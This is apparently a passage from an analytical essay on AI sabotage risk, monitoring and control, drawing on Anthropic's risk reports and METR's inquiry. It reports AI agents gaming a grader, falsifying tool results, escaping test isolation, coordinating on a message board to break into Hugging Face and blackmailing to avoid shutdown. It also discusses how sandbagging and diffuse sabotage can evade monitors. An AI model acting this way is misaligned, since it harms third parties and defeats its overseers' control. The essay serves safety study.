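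Suppose an honest model makes a serious error in 5% of its tasks, and the company suspects that its model is adding deliberate errors, which bring the rate to 6%. The company accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest model and a 5% risk of clearing a saboteur. The number of tasks it has to check is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2,$$

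where $p_0$ is the honest rate, $p_1$ is the suspected rate and 1.645 is the value from the normal distribution that corresponds to a 5% risk. For 5% and 6%, this gives about 5,600 tasks. If the suspected rate is 10%, it gives only about 290.

Frequent sabotage is much easier to detect, as Anthropic argues. However, halving the difference in error rates roughly quadruples the number of tasks the company must check. The model at 6% has made about 56 deliberate errors by the time the company has checked 5,600 tasks, while the model at 10% has made only about 15 by the time the company has checked 290. The model that sabotages less often can therefore commit more sabotage in total before the company detects it, although it takes much longer.

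Anthropic's argument is stronger if the damage is mainly delay, because a model that spoils one extra task in a hundred then slows research by around 1%, which is too little to worry about. The total harm matters more if errors accumulate, like flaws in a safety system that nobody revisits.

The calculation also assumes that the company knows the honest rate is 5%, but it has no honest copy of the model for comparison. If it has to estimate the rate from a second set of tasks, each set needs about 11,200 tasks, and the two sets have to be equally difficult. Somebody also has to recognise every error, which is feasible for code that either runs or doesn't, but much less so for a judgement about which experiment to try next.

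A test of Anthropic's auditing methods shows the difficulty on a small scale. The company instructed versions of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to behave strangely in ten different ways, and an automated auditor found the problem in seven cases. One of the three failures involved a model that passively sandbagged research, which an auditor could mistake for ordinary lack of ability. The theory predicts this kind of failure, though a single case is weak evidence for it.

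### One plan, many copies

Companies run many copies of a model at once, and a complex plan might need different copies to do different parts. Anthropic argues that it would be hard to spread such a plan among them without anyone noticing.

A copy of a model normally starts work without knowing what other copies have been thinking. If one copy formed a plan, it would have to tell the others, for instance through shared code, internal messages or text that it asks a person to post. People or monitors read much of that text. Models could try to disguise their messages, but recent ones have struggled to invent complex ciphers that a monitor can't read. If an unusual message reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably come across it. A model's first attempt would probably be clumsy, so it might fail to spread and still reveal the model's aim.

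This is a good argument against a long and complicated conspiracy, but it is weaker against very concentrated or very diffuse sabotage. A concentrated attack may need only one copy of the model. Diffuse sandbagging needs many copies, but they don't have to communicate, because they all come from the same training. If that training produced a tendency to do careless work on safety research, every copy has it from the start.

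Anthropic also recognises an exception, in which someone tampers with the training data to put detailed instructions into every copy of the model before it begins work. The company considers it very unlikely that anyone has done this with the knowledge needed to defeat its monitoring.

The argument also depends on which channels exist and who reads them. In April, Anthropic thought agents were unlikely to make plans on the open internet, partly because few people could use Mythos Preview. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attack involving many agents at once.

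### When a late alarm is soon enough

Most of Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents is asynchronous, meaning it happens after the model has acted. This can work well for harm that people can undo. If a monitor finds a planted bug two weeks late, programmers can remove it, search for similar bugs and repeat the affected experiments. Anthropic therefore thinks that catching even a small share of targeted attempts would probably be enough, since each discovery would lead to a search for the rest. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a similar idea in his argument about low-stakes settings, where no single decision does lasting damage.

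If each bad action has a 1% chance of being detected, there is an even chance that the first 69 all go unflagged. The company can still fix the 69 resulting problems if they are reversible, but if the first action sent a copy of the model to an outside computer, detecting a later action won't recover that copy.

Anthropic makes the same division in its August report, arguing separately that it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from reversible threats, irreversible threats and diffuse sandbagging. Safeguards against irreversible threats have to stop the action before it takes effect. For example, the company limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems and requires a second employee to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it. In April, Anthropic rated the combination of its weight security, other blocking measures and later monitoring as only a weak factor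 against self-exfiltration.

It gave more weight to the claim that an escape wouldn't matter very much. It suggested that catching a model in the act might reduce future risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. Mowshowitz rejects this for newer models and sees no reason to assume an escaped Model 2 wouldn't be quite bad. The disagreement partly reflects Anthropic's high threshold for catastrophic harm. But an argument that rests on a model's limited abilities will weaken as models improve, and Anthropic already considered Mythos Preview very capable at cybersecurity.

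Many harms fall between the two cases. People can correct a false research result, but perhaps not before they have used it to decide whether to release a model. Poisoned training data is harmless if someone finds it before training starts, but if they find it afterwards, they may have to train the model again. So how late an alarm can come and still prevent harm depends on when somebody next relies on the work.

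Anthropic hopes to gain time from repetition. It reasons that a model willing to attack once would probably attack again, which gives the monitors several chances. Its calculation assumes n good opportunities and an independent probability p of attacking at each. The chance of exactly one attack is

$$P(\text{one attack}) = np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. So even at that rate, there is about a 63% chance of either no attacks or more than one.

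The 63% includes the 37% of cases in which the model never attacks, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The model attacks more than once in only 26% of cases. When it attacks at all, a single attack is more common than several, by 58% to 42%, and the share of single attacks is even higher at lower values of p. Multiple attacks become likely only if the model attacks more readily. With an average of three attacks, for instance, the chance of more than one is 80%.

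Anthropic adds that a model couldn't choose its rate of attack so precisely, and makes an exception for attacks that change the model or its instructions. The argument still holds for threats that need many actions, but it gives much less assurance against a threat that needs only one, where a late alarm may not help.

After an attack is detected, someone also has to work out what happened, find the related actions and reverse them. Anthropic expects its staff to manage this when the evidence is blatant, but it hadn't tested how well these investigations work and thinks they may miss subtler misbehaviour.

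### What a model can do, tends to do and has done

Three claims are easy to confuse in these assessments: that a model could sabotage research without getting caught (capability), that it would try if it had the chance (propensity), and that people have observed it doing so. A model can be capable of sabotage without being inclined to attempt it or ever having done it.

Anthropic has not observed hidden sabotage in real use and believes its models can't hide sabotage reliably, so it concludes that they probably have no strong propensity for it. Without that belief about capability, the lack of observations would be much weaker evidence, because a very capable saboteur would also go undetected. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that many of its other claims would fail if its models turned out to have strong covert abilities.

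The evidence for the middle step comes largely from tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that they could deliberately do worse on them. The reasoning is therefore partly circular, because a model that was good at hiding its abilities might also hide its ability to do so.

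The argument still has some force because models would probably be bad at deception before becoming good at it, and researchers would have a chance to notice the clumsy attempts. Anthropic relied on this continuity between models in its earlier reports. In April, it gave this reasoning less weight because the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview had been larger than between previous releases.

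In April, Anthropic observed that Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions or ordinary norms to get around a technical obstacle. It usually did so openly and to finish its task. Monitors caught it being dishonest about such an action, or making the action harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million of its outputs, a figure that excludes any cases they missed. Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal behind this behaviour, but thought that an extreme case could do the same damage as sabotage, for example by leaving a permanent hole in the company's security.

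Experiments can reveal behaviour that nobody has observed in real use. In summer 2026, Aengus Lynch, John Hughes and colleagues published case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in which leading models worked as autonomous agents in simulated high-stakes jobs. In different scenarios, agents secretly changed code, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, helped users commit fraud and coached whistleblowers. The study followed experiments a year earlier in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

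Two of these behaviours closely resemble the threats in the risk reports. Secretly changing code is close to targeted undermining, because the change is strong evidence of sabotage once someone finds it. Mislabelling data could be more diffuse, because people and honest models also often label things wrongly.

The simulations show that some situations lead models to act this way. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary work, because the researchers were looking for failures and selected striking ones to describe. A model may also behave better or worse if it suspects that the situation is artificial. Still, the results make it harder to argue that current models have no propensity for covert sabotage. A more defensible claim is that the propensity depends on the situation and that the dangerous situations are rare.

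Anthropic's classification allows for this by separating misalignment that appears only in some contexts from misalignment that appears everywhere. Anthropic is more confident that it would have noticed the second kind. Mowshowitz objects that this distinction is little comfort if the model is misaligned when it is sure it isn't being tested, or when it has a lot to gain.

### From "very low" to "low"

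Anthropic raised its rating in August after models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed. According to Mowshowitz, the individual claims in the August report still implied a very low risk overall, and Anthropic chose the higher rating out of caution. The company had become less sure that it would know if its models were secretly pursuing goals of their own, but it had not concluded that they were.

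Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives good reasons for this doubt. An outside partner had built tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, Claude was connected to the real internet and gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

The company found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It disclosed them on 30 July. In August, it discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

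The fourth incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the model made no effort to hide it. This weakens the inference from "nobody has seen any sabotage" to "there probably isn't any". Mowshowitz makes a similar objection and asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice. The incident doesn't show that the monitors failed on records they had processed, because the April assessment had already acknowledged that the automated monitoring of internal use didn't cover most tests.

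The final search was also easier than a search for diffuse sandbagging would be, because internet access leaves web addresses in the record that a program can look for. No such trace distinguishes a deliberately bad experiment from an ordinary one, so reading 481 million records might not show whether a model had sandbagged.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the beginning. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, also accepted the overall rating but found some of the supporting claims weak. METR's own confidence was based partly on the model's several weeks of public use without a major incident.

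A few weeks without an incident are decent evidence against frequent and obvious misbehaviour, but poor evidence about slow sabotage, which might take thousands of tasks to detect. The January break-in had also involved an early version of this model, though neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it yet. METR's observation was still correct, because the break-in happened in a test and not in public use.

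METR's October review of the August report was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

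Outsiders can reasonably think that the models are probably safe for now, because the models still make visible mistakes and people still check their work, without accepting every step of Anthropic's argument. But these reasons may not hold for the models' successors. In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but still judged it riskier than any earlier one, because it was more capable and worked with less supervision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the latest risk rating, for Mythos 5.2 in November, was still "low".

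## Many agents, one attack: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Sabotage by many copies of a model is still hypothetical in Anthropic's reports, but in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a real attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, and nobody had told them to work together.

The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers a longer period.

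### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

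Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them found a way to leave a message where other agents could read it, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board.

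The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this grader. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

This effort led the agents to attack Hugging Face in search of data that would show how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. These categories overlap, and METR didn't have time to check the automated classification in detail.

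### Who did what

On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a weakness that exposed internal files. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds more dropped other projects to join. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It became one of the attack's coordinators and assigned others to separate "lanes". In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

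The agents divided up the work as they went along. METR traced much of the earlier work on the grader to a single coordinator, which sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. It appointed recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. But it didn't lead the attack on Hugging Face. It gave out some assignments aimed at reaching the programs used in the test, and seemed to drop this effort when the agents found no connection.

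METR doesn't establish whether any agent had the whole plan. It ran an automated search for team structures but had little time to study the results. Its evidence suggests that there may have been no complete plan. Agents often joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help them, and each discovery determined what the others tried next. In the espionage campaign of 2025, the hackers' software contained the whole plan and divided it up. In the Hugging Face attack, the nearest equivalent was a message board written by multiple agents.

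### What one agent's record revealed

Most of the important actions did not look harmless. Using other people's credentials and uploading files designed to expose a company's data are strong evidence of an attack, even in a hacking test, because the agents' instructions restricted them to a specific flaw in a specific program. Many agents recognised this in their written reasoning. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra".

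A monitor reading one agent's session could therefore have caught much of the attack. OpenAI later ran its customers' automatic review system on some of the records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI hadn't applied that monitoring to these tests, so the incident is poor evidence that splitting an attack among agents defeats monitoring of single agents.

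A few pieces of the attack would have been harder to judge on their own. On the evening of 11 July, an agent read four files that other agents had put in a public dataset. The files contained information from Hugging Face's compromised servers, but the agent that read them didn't access those servers itself. Someone who saw only the download might have taken it for ordinary research, although the files' contents would have raised questions.

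The experiments that put an agent's own task at risk were also hard to interpret in isolation. An agent that crashes its own run appears to have malfunctioned, unless the overseer knows that other agents had asked it to take the risk and were waiting for the result. Seeing the scale of the attack, the chain of assignments and how one agent's discovery became another's starting point required comparing several agents' records. But each participant's record also contained traces of the message board. Once investigators knew where the board was, a simple text search found nearly all the agents that had used it.

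On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, built on work that other agents had left behind. According to OpenAI, they recovered keys and code from the earlier activity, used them to regain administrator access to a shared service, and then gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. In a later account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI said that there were five agents and that they ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

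These agents could use other agents' work without running at the same time. A monitor that reset with each test might have caught the break-in, but it would have missed where the tools came from. METR's inquiry covered events only up to 13 July, so the evidence for this episode comes from OpenAI alone.

### Why nobody stopped it

Anthropic has argued that someone would probably notice an unusual message if it reached hundreds of copies of a model. This happened at OpenAI, where an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board in May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had misused, which erased the old messages. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and a new board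 appeared the next day. OpenAI says that when the tests restarted, the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

Anthropic's argument was about models doing everyday work inside the company, where colleagues and monitors read much of what the models write. OpenAI had monitored written reasoning mainly in internal programming work, and much less in research tests like this one. A scheming model in the setting Anthropic described would also have to spread a hidden goal to copies busy with other things, but the ExploitGym agents already had the same goal because OpenAI had given them all the same kind of test.

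The incident weakens the idea that such coordination would be slow. METR found that agents often understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, most within hours. An overseer who expected to have several days to notice the messages would have been too late.

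The agents were apparently trying to pass the test, and they discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, so none of this proves that they were scheming. They often considered how to get past automated checks but rarely how to deceive people, although some described malicious changes to Hugging Face's files as routine diagnostics. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified tool results in small trials of ways to fool the grader.

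However, the investigation could easily have missed something worse. OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't question the main model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the records. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called this analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

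METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. One agent considered reporting exposed credentials but concluded that this wasn't its task. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, partly because other agents were doing the same.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Psychologists call the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do something similar when nobody has given them a harmful goal. Using five Claude models, they compared single agents with teams running on the same model. The tasks were building a system to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, building a news recommender, and writing ten consulting proposals.

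In the sepsis task, the agents had to write a program that decided which patients to treat. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. If x is the share of patients treated, the average cost is

$$4000x + 500(1-x) = 500 + 3500x.$$

To stay within $1,000, the program could treat at most one patient in seven. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so even a program that made no mistakes could treat only 14 and would miss half the cases. The agents had to decide how to trade off the spending limit against catching sepsis cases.

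Each team had a project manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models don't always make worse teams, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task. But testing a model alone evidently doesn't show how a team of its copies will behave.

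Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished system was safe. When they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's responsibility. These two differences accounted for a substantial part of the gap. An agent that keeps to its assigned part is following instructions, and a monitor that checked each part separately might find nothing wrong.

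The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team on the sepsis task.

| Arrangement | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | partial improvement with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| Agents or the manager review each part, with or without a focus on safety | no reliable improvement |
| Every programmer told to take responsibility for the whole system's safety | no reliable improvement |
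| Manager writes a safety specification for everyone | modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One programmer leads on safety and may change any part | effective with three of the five models |
| Safety lead and specification together | safety within or near the single-agent range with all five |

Making one of the eight programmers responsible for safety worked better than telling all eight that they were responsible. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a team needs both to know the overall safety goal and to have an agent with the authority to pursue it. Combining the two also improved the worst runs, which matters if one bad system could kill patients.

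The study used only Claude models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary teams fail this way. The remedy also depends on what the agent in charge is trying to achieve. The agents attacking Hugging Face had coordinators and a system of vetoes. When one agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another agent, which had supplied the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the request as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

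### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it has tightened the isolation of its test environments, with independent layers of protection so that one failure shouldn't allow an escape. It has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company is also expanding its training on how agents should behave with one another.

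Under the new plan, unauthorised coordination between agents can trigger an escalation on its own, a rule that might have changed the decision of 27 June. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed what they were doing so openly, but OpenAI made the assessment in hindsight.

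On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot service despite restrictions on internet access. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then found similar cases whose seriousness its monitors had underrated, added more blocking controls and revised its procedures for intervening.

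## When approving each output is enough, and when it is not

OpenAI's new alarms are for agents that act without anyone checking each step. Many organisations use AI more cautiously, giving it a defined task and having a person approve the result before anything happens. A mayor might work the same way with an assistant who drafts all the town's letters but can't send them. The mayor reads every draft and either signs it or hands it back, and so never seems to have to trust the assistant to run the town. If that is right, people could get a great deal of work out of a very capable AI without ever deciding whether it would be safe to give it open-ended authority.

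### Why small mistakes can stay small

Paul Christiano made the best case for this view in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the AI's average performance over a long time. In such a situation, people notice the AI's mistakes and use them in further training, and the AI stops making them before the damage adds up. Nobody has to foresee every difficult case, because the AI can handle a new kind of task badly for a while and then learn. The low-stakes assumption excludes situations where an AI could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

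Christiano measures the damage as regret, the value lost compared with using an AI that was trying to do what people want all along. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that pass before the AI can learn from a mistake. Ignoring a constant factor, the aim is to keep the total regret below

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

If the AI makes 10,000 decisions worth at most one unit each and learns from each mistake at once, the limit on its total loss is about 100 units. An AI that got everything wrong could lose up to 10,000. The AI would stay within the limit if, for example, its error rate fell to 5% by the hundredth decision and 0.5% by the ten-thousandth. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simpler learning problems, but Christiano offers only reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

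The formula also shows when approval is of little use. If 100 decisions pass before the AI can learn from a mistake, the limit rises to 10,000 units, which is no better than getting every decision wrong. If a single decision can cause a loss of 10,000 units, the limit is a million units, which allows a hundred such losses.

Plenty of ordinary work meets Christiano's conditions. When an AI writes captions for a museum's photographs, a wrong caption does little damage, a visitor or curator soon notices it, and someone can correct it in a minute. Approving each caption is enough, and checking a sample might be too.

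### What the reviewer has to know

Christiano calculates the loss from each decision by assuming the AI behaves well from then on. These losses add up to the total loss. Suppose a harmful goal needs pieces A, B and C. Producing A causes no loss, because A is harmless if the AI behaves well afterwards, and the same is true of B. The entire loss comes from C, which completes the set. A perfect reviewer would approve A and B and give C a terrible score, but C would then be a high-stakes decision, and the bound would provide little reassurance.

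A real reviewer who sees only C will find it useful and score it well. Training then has no mistake to correct and may even encourage more of the same. Regret measured by the reviewer's scores is close to zero, even though the full harm has been done.

The harm can also be spread across many decisions. Suppose that each of the 10,000 decisions does 0.3 units of damage that the reviewer can't detect. The total is 3,000 units, thirty times the limit in the earlier example, although every decision is low-stakes. Christiano wrote that even if safeguards prevented any big sudden change, things could get worse in a thousand tiny pieces that people don't understand. His argument therefore shows only that approval would be enough in low-stakes work if the reviewers could judge each decision correctly.

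In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained how hard it can be to judge an AI's output. Someone whose AI writes their emails could read each draft, wait for the reply, or look back after three years and ask whether the AI had helped them build a lasting friendship. Waiting reveals effects that nobody could have seen in the draft, but it also gives the AI more opportunity to manipulate the evidence. Christiano thinks it is very hard for a person to tell which of two versions of an infrastructure bill is better.

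The mayor has the same difficulty with much simpler documents. Every letter the assistant writes may be polite and accurate, even if over a year it has answered one builder within a day and kept the residents of one street waiting for weeks. The mayor would discover this only by sorting the letters by recipient.

### When the mistake can't be undone

A reviewer who has missed a problem can judge later work over a longer period. Christiano gave Filan the example of an AI that gets good weekly reviews by faking its results. Its manager finds out a week later and starts judging its work over a month, so faking no longer earns good reviews. This remedy works for every failure that people have seen so far. Any remaining failures therefore take longer, or are more elaborate, than those people have seen.

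An AI that cared only about its reviews would learn to avoid any deception that people would later discover. It could still gain from a deception that they never discovered, or discovered only after losing control of the reviews. Christiano described this as fooling people "in this irreversible way" and thought it was unclear whether it could happen. That uncertainty is part of the problem, because after years of good work from an AI, it would be expensive to stop using it over a failure that nobody had seen.

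He also gave a case that doesn't depend on accumulation. An AI that decided to start killing people once in a quadrillion decisions would have excellent average performance but would still be a terrible system to use.

### A backdoor that began with good work

People have already used a long series of acceptable contributions to prepare an attack. One such attack targeted XZ Utils, a free data compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack in his *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

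In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless contribution. More followed, and they still seem fine in retrospect. The next spring, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. The people behind these accounts were probably invented, since their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems, gave Jia Tan a growing role. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code to the project directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. In February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden in a kind of file that reviewers seldom read closely. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

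Collin was right to accept Jia Tan's early contributions to XZ, judged on their own merits. But together they built trust, which nobody had to approve separately. Once Jia Tan had a maintainer's powers, the backdoor didn't need anyone else's approval. The XZ case is therefore mainly a warning against exempting work from review because its author has a good record, a temptation that Anthropic also foresees with Claude.

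An earlier step is a better example of a piece that passes review. In June 2023 another account, probably also part of the attack, proposed a change that could have been an innocent way to make the program faster. Collin reworked the change before it went in, and the backdoor later relied on it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, discovered the XZ backdoor partly by luck. According to The Intercept (2024), he was trying to improve his computer's performance when he noticed a program using more processing power than it should. He traced the problem to XZ, privately warned Linux distributors on 28 March and published his findings the next day. TechTarget quotes him as saying that the bad versions had not yet spread widely and were mostly in pre-release software. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that he seems to have caught the backdoor before anyone could exploit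 it.

Freund found the backdoor by noticing its effect on the system as a whole, not by reviewing contributions. Some Linux distributors had seen errors a few weeks earlier, but Jia Tan supplied a misleading fix and then a new version of the backdoor that avoided the errors. Nobody knows how many similar attacks remain undiscovered, so Freund's discovery is little evidence of how often such attacks will be caught.

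### Harm that nobody plans

Jia Tan intended the result, but approved outputs could also add up to a disaster that nobody intended, as Christiano describes in *What failure looks like* (2019). His first scenario starts from the fact that measurable goals are easier to pursue. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. A company can increase profits by serving its customers or by manipulating them. AI can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever improves the measurement, so it may widen the gap between the measurement and what people wanted.

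Each result would look good by the standard people had chosen. For a while, they would notice the worst problems and choose better measures. Christiano fears that this work would become too complicated for people and that they would hand it over to AI, which would again pursue something measurable. Most people might never agree that things had gone wrong, partly because many really would be getting richer.

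In his second scenario, AI systems seek influence and would at first gain it much as Jia Tan did, by being useful and looking harmless. They would stop cooperating only when people could no longer recover from many systems failing at once. Companies that were good at fixing small failures might never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the first scenario is likely enough to worry about, though its author doesn't consider any of the objections decisive. There are good grounds for doubt, since people have long known that officials and managers manipulate figures, and they respond with inspections, elections and lawsuits. The scenario also lacks detail, and if nobody would agree that it was happening, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The risk depends mostly on whether people could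 still check the figures independently. A town that surveys its residents about crime can catch a police force that hides reports, but not if the same AI handles both the reports and the survey.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, companies and governments could do well without most people and would have less reason to look after them.

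Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system does what its local instructions require. A firm that replaces its accountants with an AI may get better accounts, and a ministry that has an AI draft its regulations may get clearer ones. A reviewer would find no mistake to reject in either case, as with the agents that drained their shared energy reserve.

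*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises several objections. People would still own the capital, so the income from AI would go to them. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. A few owners and officials might end up with nearly all the power, but that differs from everyone losing it, and those few would have strong reasons to keep control. The author guesses that all of humanity losing power after the technical problem of alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The author adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good for people, who are often selfish and incompetent.

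The point about ownership is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is little comfort to people who own almost nothing. The author also found the idea more convincing than expected after working out a version in which companies compete to sell AIs that flatter users and play down risks.

Another objection is that people can respond to a gradual problem as it develops, perhaps with help from AI. That is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but steps that are easy to reverse one at a time can be hard to reverse together. A hospital that lets an AI read its X-rays can go back to using radiologists if it is unhappy with the results. But if every hospital does the same and young doctors stop training as radiologists, going back would take many years. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in such skills even before AI can fully replace them.

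Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. They show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have often organised against technologies they disliked. Jedlička thinks conflict over AI could change the course of AI or even be more disruptive than the technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect it to be difficult because companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Neither side can measure which force would be stronger, so Kulveit and colleagues' paper is more convincing as an account of what approval can miss than as a forecast.

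### How much there is to approve

Programming shows how approval works in practice. According to The Decoder, Google says that AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and that its developers then reviewed that code. In October, Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't measure how closely people read the code or whether anyone examines what many changes do together.

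Review can still be demanding. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Weale, Yang and Biernat describe leaving an AI to look for ways to speed up one of Google's software projects. After 11 hours, they accepted two of its changes and rejected four. The project also had nearly 17,000 automated tests. But six proposals are few enough to consider carefully, and speed is easy to measure.

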